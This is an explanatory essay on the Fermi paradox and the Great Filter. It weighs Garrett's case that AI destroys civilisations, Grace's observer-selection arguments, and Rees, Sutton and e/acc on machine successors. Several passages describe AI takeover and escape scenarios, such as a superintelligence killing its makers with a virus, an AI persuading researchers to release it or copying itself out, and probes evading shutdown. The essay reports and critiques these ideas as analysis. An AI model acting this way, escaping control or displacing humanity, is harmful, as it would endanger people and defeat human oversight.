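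This depends on how severe a future filter the model allows. It assumes that at least one intelligent species in a hundred becomes detectable and that such civilisations last at least a century, so no future filter in the model can be nearly as severe as the one in the "filter ahead of us" row. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the chance of becoming detectable were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars would greatly reduce that uncertainty about past steps, so Bostrom's worry about Mars still holds despite their argument.

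They regard universal self-destruction as highly speculative, since nobody can make reliable claims about how every alien society would behave. But Bostrom thinks it is not far-fetched that a single technology could destroy almost all of them.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that life is too rare for humanity to have any neighbours, and a 60 per cent chance that civilisations are common. Suppose that in either case there is a 5 per cent chance of a universal trap that stops every civilisation from expanding, and that common civilisations would be visible without it. The sky is silent if life is rare (40 per cent) or if civilisations are common and the trap exists (3 per cent). Given the silence, the probability of the trap is 5 out of 43, or about 12 per cent. This is more than double the initial 5 per cent, but rare life is still the more likely explanation.

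A disputed principle called the self-indication assumption gives a different answer. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes it as treating your own existence as evidence for theories in proportion to how many observers they predict. If the common-life theory predicts a million times as many civilisations at our stage, it gets a million times the weight, and the probability of the trap in the example rises from 12 per cent to over 99.99 per cent. Katja Grace used this kind of reasoning in 2010 to argue that the filter lies ahead.

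Many philosophers reject the principle because anyone who accepts it must be almost certain, before looking at any other evidence, that the universe contains as many observers as possible. Someone who rejects it and thinks life might be extremely rare has little reason to fear the silence of the sky.

Even if the silent sky is a sound warning, it would be hard to act on. If nearly all of 10^18 civilisations failed, many of them presumably noticed the silence and took precautions. So any precaution that most civilisations would think of has probably already failed.

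### What searches have ruled out

Ellery reports that searches with two infrared space telescopes found no Dyson spheres around individual stars, though dust around young stars and red giants can look like them. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight and only a small number where one could have been using more than half.

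These limits apply to civilisations that use a great deal of energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that conspicuous galaxy-spanning civilisations are rare or absent, but argues that machines could have spread less visibly. To hide their waste heat, such machines would probably have left most starlight unused. Humanity might therefore not be first, even if most of the cosmic endowment is still available.

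Ellery suggests looking for self-copying probes in our own solar system. A probe that built nuclear reactors from lunar material might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium on the Moon. Traces of mining on asteroids would be harder to tell from the effects of natural processes. Nobody has searched the Moon thoroughly enough to rule out a small probe or its remains.

### Civilisations that expand until they meet

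Hanson later developed a model in which other civilisations do fill the universe but are still too far away for us to see. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls these civilisations "grabby". In the model, they all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and keep expanding until they meet each other. No new civilisation can arise in a region they have taken.

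The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If life must pass six hard steps, the chance of finishing them grows with the sixth power of the time available. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is therefore a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. On this reasoning, most civilisations should appear around small stars in the distant future. Expanding civilisations would explain why humanity is here now through another observer selection effect, because anyone who arrived much later would find the universe already full.

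The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a different kind of evidence:

- **The number of hard steps** comes from Earth's history. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. Hard steps should leave roughly equal gaps, so these figures imply about 12 and 4 steps. After other adjustments, the researchers use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
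- **The rate at which expanding civilisations appear** comes from today's date. They treat humanity, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random example of a civilisation that might start to expand. This gives the rate to within about a factor of two.
- **The speed of expansion** comes from the empty sky. Ignoring the expansion of space, settlers who set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before they arrived. At 95 per cent of light speed, they would be visible for only about 50 million. Since astronomers see no occupied regions, the researchers infer that expansion is faster than half the speed of light.

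With these values, expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so neighbouring civilisations are very roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. Humanity's descendants would meet another such civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years.

The model also covers quiet civilisations, which never expand. We should expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every expanding one. We should expect one to be active now only if that ratio is above ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Finding another civilisation in our galaxy would therefore imply that civilisations like ours hardly ever expand, which was Hanson's original warning.

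The weakest part of the model is its premise that humanity appeared unusually early. If planets around small stars are almost never habitable, perhaps because of violent flares, humanity isn't especially early and aliens aren't needed to explain its timing. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection works only if nearly all such planets are ruled out, including ocean worlds where flares may matter less. Their estimate of how often civilisations appear also relies on a single example, humanity.

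The 2026 paper on quiet expansion disputes the assumption that occupied regions look different from unoccupied ones. Hanson and colleagues themselves consider that the differences may be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. In that case, the empty sky no longer shows that expansion is fast, and careful searches might find the edges of occupied regions as huge circles in the sky. Without such a discovery, the model is hard to test, because for now the sky looks the same whether there are fast-moving aliens or none.

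### A smaller share and a smaller loss

If the model is right, humanity's share of the reachable universe is much smaller than Bostrom assumed. The reachable universe contains nearly 40 billion galaxies at the density Hanson and colleagues use. A civilisation that ended up with 30 million galaxies would have about one in 1,300 of them, and a civilisation with 100,000 would have one in 380,000. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives would fall to between 3 × 10^52 and 8 × 10^54. Numbers that size still outweigh any ordinary benefit in an expected-value calculation.

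Rivals could have a bigger effect on how much is lost if humanity dies out. If they eventually settled most of the galaxies that humanity would have settled, as in one of Tarsney's cancelling events, the loss would be the difference in value between what humanity's descendants would have done with those galaxies and what the rivals did. If the rivals' civilisation were 90 per cent as valuable, the loss would be about a tenth of the value of humanity's share, plus whatever was lost before they arrived. If they filled space with misery, the loss could be greater than if the galaxies had stayed empty.

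In that case, a pandemic that killed everyone would leave the galaxies to other civilisations, but an AI that killed everyone and then expanded would occupy them itself and keep others out. For someone who expects other civilisations to use the galaxies well, the AI takeover would be far worse. This comparison depends on what aliens value, and there is no evidence about that.

### The cosmic host

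In his draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom considers civilisations that humanity may never meet. The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain advanced civilisations however rare they were.

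Members of the host might share norms, even if they were too far apart to communicate. A powerful civilisation could predict how humans would behave and base its treatment of beings they care about on that prediction, which would give humans a reason to consider its wishes. Bostrom also offers moral reasons for deference, using the example of a passenger in a sleeping compartment who is strong enough to close the window but may have a duty to leave it open because everyone else wants it open.

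He concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates with the host and respects its norms. Trying to fill as many galaxies as possible with human values could then be a mistake even if it succeeded. In the reasoning behind the 10^58 lives, by contrast, every unused star is a loss.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about how advanced AIs and aliens would think and what they would want. Developers would also need to know the host's norms before they could train an AI to follow them. Bostrom suggests that humanity could keep its options open until it knows more, but he admits that the host might care what people decide now.

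## Could AI be the Great Filter?

AI looks like a good fit for Bostrom's idea of a future filter, a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that then destroys it. A species that builds computers will probably try to build intelligent ones. But an AI that destroyed its makers might go on to settle the galaxy itself, which nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could not do.

### Garrett's argument

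Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, made the best-known case for AI as the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024). He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early on. He describes two ways it could destroy them. While AI is still a tool, rival groups turn it into weapons, and machines that decide faster than people can follow let a conflict escalate into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might regard living things as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and release a virus to kill them. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because bodies need constant maintenance and wear out quickly, so the AI would gain little.

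Settling other planets might protect a civilisation, but Garrett expects AI to arrive first. AI can advance quickly because it depends mainly on computation and data, while space travel requires a lot of energy, better materials and ways to keep people alive in harsh places. Some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. Garrett thinks the order will be the same everywhere. A typical civilisation would therefore be detectable only from its first radio transmissions until its AI disaster. He estimates that this period, the L of the Drake equation, lasts 100 to 200 years.

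He takes the three astronomical factors in the equation to multiply to about 0.1. For the other three, the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise, he uses a combined value of 0.1, which he calls optimistic. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at one time is then

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

With L at 100 to 200 years, N is one or two. Sagan estimated N at a million, mostly because he thought the average civilisation would last ten million years.

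Garrett concludes that AI could explain why searches have found nothing. Large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time, so they would probably miss a handful of civilisations scattered across the galaxy. He calls for strict worldwide regulation of AI, though he thinks it may be impossible to achieve.

### What the radio silence can show

Garrett bases his value for L on a forecast about AI and space travel. He then checks that this value is consistent with the lack of detected alien signals, but many other values are too. The table shows how many civilisations the galaxy would contain at one time if the biological and social factors were smaller or civilisations lasted longer.

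| Combined chance of life, intelligence and technology | L = 200 years | L = 10,000 years | L = 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett's value) | 2 | 100 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 1 |
| One in ten billion | 0.000000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |

Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1. At one in a million, the galaxy would have only one civilisation at a time even if each lasted ten million years, so nothing would need to destroy them early.

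Even with Garrett's optimistic value, the lack of detected signals doesn't imply that civilisations are short-lived. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy's disc, the nearest would typically be more than 200 light years away. The chance of one being within 60 light years, roughly the limit for detecting ordinary transmissions like ours, would be only about 1 per cent. A powerful signal aimed at Earth could be detected from much further away, but we have no idea whether anyone would send one. We therefore can't tell from radio searches so far whether civilisations last 200 years or ten million. The stronger evidence against long-lived civilisations is that none seems to have settled the galaxy.

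### Nearly every civilisation would have to fail

If N is 0.01 × L, a new civilisation appears about once a century. Over five billion years, less than half the age of the galaxy, that makes 50 million civilisations. If AI destroyed all but one in a million of them, 50 would be left.

A single civilisation that escapes the filter and expands might be enough to settle the galaxy. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, with an upper limit of two million. The chance that a civilisation escapes and expands must be below about one in 50 million for an unsettled galaxy to be the likely outcome.

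Rare survivors would also raise L, as in Sagan's estimate. If one civilisation in a million lasted a billion years, these survivors would add 1,000 years to the average, several times Garrett's estimate.

Garrett says that "almost all" civilisations collapse, and he thinks all of them will probably misjudge the effects of AI badly. That may be true of a typical civilisation, but 50 million civilisations would include some unusual ones. One might settle a nearby habitable planet long before it built a computer, and another might have a single government that banned AI research for centuries.

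The rarer civilisations are, the weaker the filter needed to explain the silence. If the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology is one in a million, only about 500 civilisations have arisen in five billion years, and AI would have to stop nearly all of them. At one in a billion, the expected number falls to a half, and the silence needs no further explanation. So AI is most believable as a filter if other obstacles have already kept civilisations rare.

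### Would settling other planets help?

Garrett argues that a civilisation spread over several planets would be safer. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, people on the others could survive and learn from the mistake. The civilisation could also test dangerous systems at remote outposts.

How well settling other planets would protect humanity depends on the disaster. A nuclear war on Earth would not hit a settlement on Mars, and a virus could not get there unless somebody carried it. The settlers would still need to make their own air, food, medicines and computer chips, because supplies from Earth would stop.

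Thorstad's doubt about Mars colonies applies here, since a superintelligence able to take over the Earth could presumably follow the settlers by spacecraft or radio. Remote testing has a similar problem, because researchers on Earth need a connection to receive the results, and the AI could use that connection to send out a copy of itself or to persuade them to release it.

If settling other planets does not protect people from a superintelligence, a civilisation that reached space before building one would not be safe either. L would depend on when AI arrived and whether its makers could control it. The race between AI and space travel, from which Garrett derives his estimate of 100 to 200 years, would matter much less.

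### An AI that outlives its makers

The main objection to Garrett's argument is that killing a civilisation does not stop its machines from expanding. An AI that destroyed its makers and then surrounded stars with solar collectors would be just as visible as living settlers who did the same, so the filter has to stop both to explain the silence.

Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the galaxy despite the long journeys. He treats the apparent absence of such civilisations as more evidence for a filter. But he describes two disasters and explains why the machines would be destroyed in only one of them. A nuclear war could destroy the AI along with the people who ran its power stations. A superintelligence that released a virus would survive, and by Garrett's own account it would no longer need its makers.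 He gives no reason why it would then die out or fail to spread into space.

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) expects machines to outlast their makers. He argues that any advanced alien civilisation we meet is likely to be an AI and would threaten our existence.

Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed in 2024 that evolution might not govern AI as it governs living things, so AI might lack their drive to expand. The LessWrong post *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding afterwards. Acquiring more matter and energy helps with almost any goal, and so does removing potential rivals.

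An AI might not expand into space if it could complete its goal on one planet, though even then it might want more computers to check its work or spare copies of itself. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, surveys two other possibilities in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. John Smart's transcension hypothesis predicts that advanced civilisations turn inwards and build ever denser and more efficient computers. The aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković predicts that they wait for the universe to cool so that they can compute more with the same energy. But a civilisation that did either could still send out a few probes, if only to stop others from taking resources it wanted later.

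The most convincing version of the AI filter therefore involves fairly limited machines. They could cause a war or a collapse, but could not keep factories running after the people had died. This is a real danger, but it's closer to Sagan's fear of nuclear war than to the usual fear of superintelligence.

### How silence affects three hypotheses

A simple calculation shows how much the objection matters. Suppose someone considers three hypotheses: life is rare; civilisations are common, and AI kills them but stays quiet; or civilisations are common, and AI kills them and expands. Before looking at the sky, she gives the first an illustrative probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each.

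She then estimates how likely an empty sky would be if each hypothesis were true. She multiplies each estimate by that hypothesis's starting probability and scales the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives her new probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Before looking | Chance of an empty sky | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | 50% | 100% | 66.4% |
| AI kills and stays quiet | 25% | 100% | 33.2% |
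| AI kills and expands | 25% | 1% | 0.3% |

The silence nearly eliminates expanding AI as an explanation of what happened to other civilisations. It would also nearly eliminate a fourth hypothesis, that civilisations are common, survive AI and expand. But rare life is still twice as likely as quiet AI, just as it was before she looked. To choose between them she needs other evidence, such as how easily life begins or how likely a dangerous AI would be to expand.

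The 1 per cent chance of an empty sky is the most uncertain figure in the table. As in Hanson and colleagues' model of expanding civilisations, people can only look out from a region that no AI has reached, and a frontier moving at close to the speed of light would give them very little warning. If the chance is 50 per cent instead, the probability of expanding AI falls only from 25 to 14 per cent. The higher figure makes sense if the AIs started in distant galaxies, but much less sense for Garrett's civilisations, which are all in the Milky Way and have had billions of years to cross it.

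Some people take the silence as reassurance about AI on Earth. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an online essay, argues that unless humanity is unique, something must limit growth before a civilisation or its machines can consume resources without end. On this view, the limit might be self-destruction, but AIs that consume everything around them are not a serious worry.

The argument depends on humanity not being unique. If life is so rare that no other civilisation has ever built an AI, the absence of visible aliens is not evidence about how an AI would behave. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI from Earth will kill everyone and spread through the galaxy should still think so after learning that nobody else exists. The expanding-AI objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI explains the Fermi paradox, but it does little to show that AI is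 safe.

### Grace's argument from observer selection

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She applied the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours theories that predict more observers like us, to an AI that takes over the reachable universe. Her earlier argument for a future filter, *SIA doomsday* (2010), uses the same assumption.

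If an AI from Earth is going to transform our part of the universe, our civilisation will have passed the entire filter. Any earlier civilisation in the same position would already have transformed this part of the universe, which looks untouched. We would therefore have to be the first in roughly the whole region from which light has had time to reach us. Nearly every other planet would have failed at an earlier step, so very few civilisations would ever get as far as ours.

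The self-indication assumption counts heavily against an expanding AI. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first. In one, a single civilisation reaches our stage, and its AI expands. In the other, a million civilisations reach our stage and something stops them all. Under the assumption, the second theory gets a million times the weight, so the probability of an expanding AI drops from a half to about one in a million.

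The reasoning that makes an expanding AI unlikely makes peaceful settlement of the galaxy just as unlikely, and suggests that something other than such an AI will stop us. Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that Grace had shown that "given a great filter, self-indication implies doom". Grace's reassurance also does not cover an AI that kills everyone and stays on Earth. The self-indication assumption makes that kind of AI more likely, because an AI that stays on its home planet would allow many civilisations to reach our stage.

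Grace also considered a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who ever exist. The result depends on who counts as an observer. If AIs count, we should not expect a takeover that fills the galaxies with them, because we would then be very unlikely to find ourselves among the few humans who came before it. If only humans count, the principle makes an AI that ends humanity soon more likely, because such an AI would keep the total number of humans low. Around 100 billion people have been born so far. Someone picked at random from all humans would have an even chance of being among them if the eventual total were 200 billion, but only one chance in 2,000 if it were 200 trillion.

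Grace's argument is much weaker for the many philosophers who reject the self-indication assumption, which can overwhelm ordinary evidence. Grace estimates that someone who thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lay ahead, and otherwise expected a very weak future filter, would end up fairly confident of a large one after applying the assumption. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* quotes another example, from Jay Olson and Toby Ord, in which two experts leave you evenly divided over whether the fastest practical speed for settling the universe is 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light. The assumption should make you 99.9 per cent sure of the slower speed, because slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage. It seems odd to become so confident about this without studying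 spacecraft.

Mark Xu's own reply, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts the assumption for the sake of argument but draws a different conclusion. A civilisation that settled many galaxies could use a tiny part of its resources to run computer simulations of people in our situation. Xu supposes that it creates a trillion times as many such people as there would be in a universe where young civilisations are common but always fail. If simulated people count as observers, the assumption then favours the expanding civilisation by a trillion to one. It implies that we are probably in a simulation, and provides little evidence about what happens to civilisations outside one.

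This reply may not help anyone who is deciding what to do about AI. A person's choices affect the future of the galaxy mainly if she is not in a simulation. If she considers only the case where she is not, she can leave simulated people out of the calculation, and Grace's original argument applies again. If she is in a simulation, whoever runs it might switch it off before her descendants leave Earth, because simulating a whole galaxy would take much more computing power than simulating one planet.

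### Machines that stay, hide or stop

Three proposals from 2026 are meant to explain why machines might leave no visible trace. Sergey Popov published one of them in May in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. As Ivliev summarises it, Popov expects civilisations to become too complicated for their biological members to manage, who will therefore hand more and more decisions to AI. In his account, people may dream of settling the galaxy for prestige or romance, but a rational AI would see no point in it.

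Popov's explanation does not require a war or a murderous AI. However, what is rational for an AI depends on its goals. An AI that wants to preserve its civilisation has a good reason to place copies of its knowledge around other stars, where a disaster at home could not destroy them. Popov's account can explain the silence only if almost no AI in the galaxy has a goal that more space or resources would serve.

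Ivliev makes this objection and estimates how cheap such backups would be. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about as much energy as a large power station produces in half a day. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each probe that arrived built two or three more, there could be up to a billion within a few million years. He argues that sending them is rational whenever

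pV > c

where p is the chance, over a billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is how much it values its survival, and c is the cost.

The formula leaves out the risk that the backups become dangerous. A distant probe might develop different goals and return as a rival. Ivliev expects the senders to inspect their probes and keep the ability to shut them down, but an order takes a century to reach a probe 100 light years away.

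He thinks the silence is explained by no old civilisation within reach of the Sun ever having got as far as running automated industry in space, a stage he guesses humanity might reach in 50 to 200 years. His machines would spread quietly, but his explanation doesn't rely on this, because if no civilisation reached that stage, there were no probes of any kind for us to see.

Ivliev's reply to Popov also counts against Ivliev's own view. He points out that civilisations have different values, so they would not all refuse to expand. By the same reasoning, if many civilisations reached the stage of automated industry, at least one would probably build something large enough for us to notice.

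Dougan thinks that falling birth rates end civilisations, so he has to explain why their machines don't carry on without them. He suggests that machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working once nobody is left to use them. He then treats the lack of any sign of alien civilisations as evidence that machines cannot become conscious, since conscious machines would have colonised the universe.

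His population forecast is shaky. He writes that global fertility has fallen by 15 per cent a year since 2016, but also that it fell from 2.5 to 2.2 children per woman over five years, which is less than 3 per cent a year. The forecast also leaves plenty of time for spaceflight, because it has two billion people still alive in 2200. Ivliev roughly estimates that humanity might already have automated industry in space by then.

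The claim about consciousness is weaker still. With suitable instructions and equipment that can carry them out, a probe could land on an asteroid, collect metal and build a copy of itself without having any experiences. If it can also repair itself and find its own energy, it can keep working after its makers die. Tegmark's worry about a universe full of unconscious AIs assumes this kind of machine. Dougan's inference also requires other civilisations to have built such machines. If life is too rare for that, the absence of alien machines is no evidence about whether a machine on Earth could be conscious.

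## Machine successors: Rees's post-human future and the case for welcoming it

Martin Rees expects electronic minds to outlast humans. He made the case in *On the Future* and in many essays and interviews, starting from astronomy rather than from what today's AI can do. Some people who share his forecast want to hasten the transition, while others think humanity should slow it down or steer it.

### From the Sun's lifetime to electronic minds

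Rees told McLachlan (2019) in *On the future* that "an awareness of the far future" sets cosmologists apart. The Sun formed 4.5 billion years ago and has about six billion left. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he writes that any creatures alive to see the Sun die will differ from us as much as we differ from a bug. Evolution after humans could last as long as the evolution that produced us, and he expects its results to be "even more wonderful".

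This part of the argument doesn't depend on AI. Sagan took ten million years as the typical lifespan of a successful species, and the Sun's remaining life is 600 times that. Saying that machines will come next is a much stronger claim.

Rees expects a post-human future partly because technology moves so fast. Natural selection needs a few thousand centuries to produce a new species, but people who design their successors might do it in a few centuries. He called this "secular intelligent design" in a television interview quoted by Mind Matters (2018). He also thinks brains are near their limits. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he argues that chemistry and metabolism restrict the size and power of "wet" brains but not of silicon computers.

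Computers also have limits, but they could be much more efficient than brains. Under the assumptions behind Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives, a brain uses about 7,000 times the physical minimum energy for the same computation.

Machines also have an advantage in space. Rees expects swarms of small robots to explore the whole solar system this century, and larger robots to follow and build huge structures, which is easier without gravity. He writes that each improvement in robots weakens the practical case for sending people, although he'd like to see people go anyway. Journeys beyond the nearest stars take longer than a human lifetime, so he leaves them to post-humans, who could be machines or living creatures that had stopped ageing or learned to hibernate.

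Rees predicts in *Curtains For Us All?* that the post-human era will probably begin among settlers on Mars rather than on Earth. Their bodies would be poorly suited to Mars, so they'd have a strong reason to alter their genes or connect themselves to machines.

Rees is less consistent about what happens to everyone else. In the *Nautilus* essay, he writes that inorganic intelligence might overtake or transcend humans within a century or two. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he finds it more plausible that people on Earth carry on as humans, with some setbacks and some evolution, while life spreads elsewhere. Both can be true only if machines overtake people without replacing them. He also admits, in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), that technological forecasts rarely look even a few centuries ahead.

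### Why the aliens we detect might be machines

Rees and Mario Livio apply the same reasoning to other planets in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Many stars are much older than the Sun, and life near one of them might have begun a billion years before ours. If it developed as ours has, its biological civilisation would have lasted a few thousand years and its machines could have lasted ever since, so we would be very unlikely to observe it during its biological phase. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, has made the same argument, according to Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*.

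The reasoning works even if most machines don't outlast their makers. Suppose every civilisation stays biological for 1,000 years after it develops technology, and machines that outlast their makers last a billion years. The table shows how the odds change with the share of civilisations whose machines survive.

| Civilisations whose machines survive | Average machine phase | Chance that a civilisation existing now consists of machines |
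|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion years | 99.9999% |
| One in a thousand | 1 million years | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 1,000 years | 50% |
| One in a billion | 1 year | 0.1% |

These are the odds for civilisations that exist, but we would detect only the conspicuous ones. Rees and Livio think machines may lead "quiet, contemplative lives", though the previous section gave reasons to doubt this. If they are right, their prediction about what we would find is weaker. Machine civilisations might outnumber biological ones by a million to one, but if each is a million times harder to detect, the first aliens we find are as likely to be biological as machine.

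Rees and Livio add that we won't be able to understand the machines' motives, which is another reason not to assume they will be quiet.

They advise astronomers to look for Dyson spheres and for alien objects in our solar system, as well as for messages. A radio signal would more likely be a by-product of some machine, or even a malfunction, than something meant for us. We might also fail to recognise a message, because efficient compression makes a signal look like random noise. Rees wrote the *Nautilus* essay soon after astronomers noticed a star flickering irregularly. The flickering prompted speculation about giant artificial structures, but later observations pointed to dust.

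### How Rees judges the outcome

Rees finds the prospect inspiring. If Earth turns out to have the only life in the galaxy, he writes in the *Nautilus* essay, people matter enormously as the "transient precursor" to a machine culture that spreads far into space. He also sees this future as a reason to avoid disaster now, telling the Academy of Achievement that the world ending soon would "foreclose the billion-year future of post-human evolution". Bostrom makes a similar argument about astronomical stakes, but he counts the loss in human lives, while the successors Rees has in mind would not be human.

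Rees's concern about the present is practical. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk about his book *On the Future*, he said he worried, particularly about biotechnology and cyber technology, that "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone".

Rees and Livio write that we should "surely welcome" the machines' dominance if they are conscious, but that the post-human future looks bleak if they are what philosophers call "zombies", beings that behave as if they were conscious but have no experiences. They think the question of machine consciousness is crucial, though some people dismiss it as a matter of words, like asking whether submarines swim.

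The argument needs a reason here, not just the word "surely". Being conscious would mean that the machines' lives could go well or badly for them, but it would not make those lives good or give the machines any reason to treat people kindly. A conscious AI could kill everyone on Earth and then create copies of itself that suffer. Tegmark's "conquerors" and "descendants" might be equally conscious, but few people would be as happy to hand over to the conquerors as to the descendants.

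### The case for machine heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed machine successors in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He described future robots as the children of our minds, who would eventually go their own way while humanity, like an elderly parent, faded out. He also argued that a person is a pattern rather than a particular body, so some people might join the machines by copying their minds into computers. This claim about identity goes further than Dyson's assumption about consciousness, because a copy could be conscious without being the same person.

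Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, took a similar position in an argument with Elon Musk that Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0*. By Tegmark's account, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds go free. Musk asked how Page could be confident that these minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "speciesist", of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

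The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, has set out the argument more explicitly. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four steps:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

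Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, and he includes succession by humans who have enhanced themselves with AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a talk in which he made the same four points.

The first step leaves more room for choice than he suggests, since governments that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step fits the relationship between humans and other animals, but among people, the most intelligent don't usually hold the most power.

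In *The future of AI*, Sutton also says people should embrace the creation of designed beings "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life creates designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could understand and redesign themselves, which is also how Tegmark defines Life 3.0.

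The contrast between copying and designing assumes that designers understand what they make. Today's developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of data and can't fully explain what the training produces, so in this respect current AI is more like a child than an engineered object such as a bridge.

### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its followers claim support from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the movement, writes under the pen name Beff in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that it aims to follow the "will of the universe". He believes thermodynamics favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, because these are better at finding and using free energy, the energy available to do work. The movement has "no particular allegiance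 to the biological substrate", so it doesn't matter to its followers whether living things or machines use this energy.

The idea has some basis in physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy, a measure of how thoroughly energy has spread out, never falls. A Dyson sphere would take in sunlight from a surface at about 5,800 degrees above absolute zero and give off heat at perhaps 300, and that heat would carry roughly 20 times as much entropy as the sunlight. But a cloud of dust at the same temperature would produce just as much entropy, so the second law gives no reason to favour a civilisation over dust, let alone a good civilisation over a bad one.

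A civilisation could have a thermodynamic reason to delay using its energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, who proposed the aestivation hypothesis, estimated that a civilisation could do about 10^30 times as much computation with the same energy if it stored that energy until the universe had cooled.

Even if the physical tendency is real, it doesn't follow that people should advance it. Bodies tend to decay, and doctors still try to slow the decay. If the tendency were irresistible, it would continue without a movement to help it along. Someone who wants to speed it up has to show that reaching its outcome sooner would be better, which depends on what that outcome is.

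### Does the successor have to be conscious?

Page's charge of speciesism makes sense if silicon beings have experiences and people ignore them because of what those beings are made of. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks the machines might have no experiences. Sutton's ethical case has the same weakness. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If such systems can't suffer or want anything, it's hard to see how restraining them would wrong them.

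Some people might value knowledge, beauty or complexity for their own sake, even with nobody there to experience them, and they could welcome a galaxy of unconscious machines. Tegmark and Rees could not, so they would need to know whether the machines were conscious before approving of them as successors. Nobody currently has a reliable test for consciousness, and a machine trained on what people write about their feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

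For anyone who takes the cosmic stakes seriously and thinks consciousness matters, this is a strong argument for patience. By Bostrom's exchange rate, ten million years of delay loses as much expected value as one percentage point of existential risk. A century of research into consciousness would therefore be worth the wait if it raised the chance of a conscious successor by one in ten million. Benefits to people alive now, such as cures for diseases, might still be a reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper, but that argument no longer depends on the cosmic stakes.

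### Do people have to agree to it?

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable because no one has the authority to prevent it, since it would then happen even to people who object.

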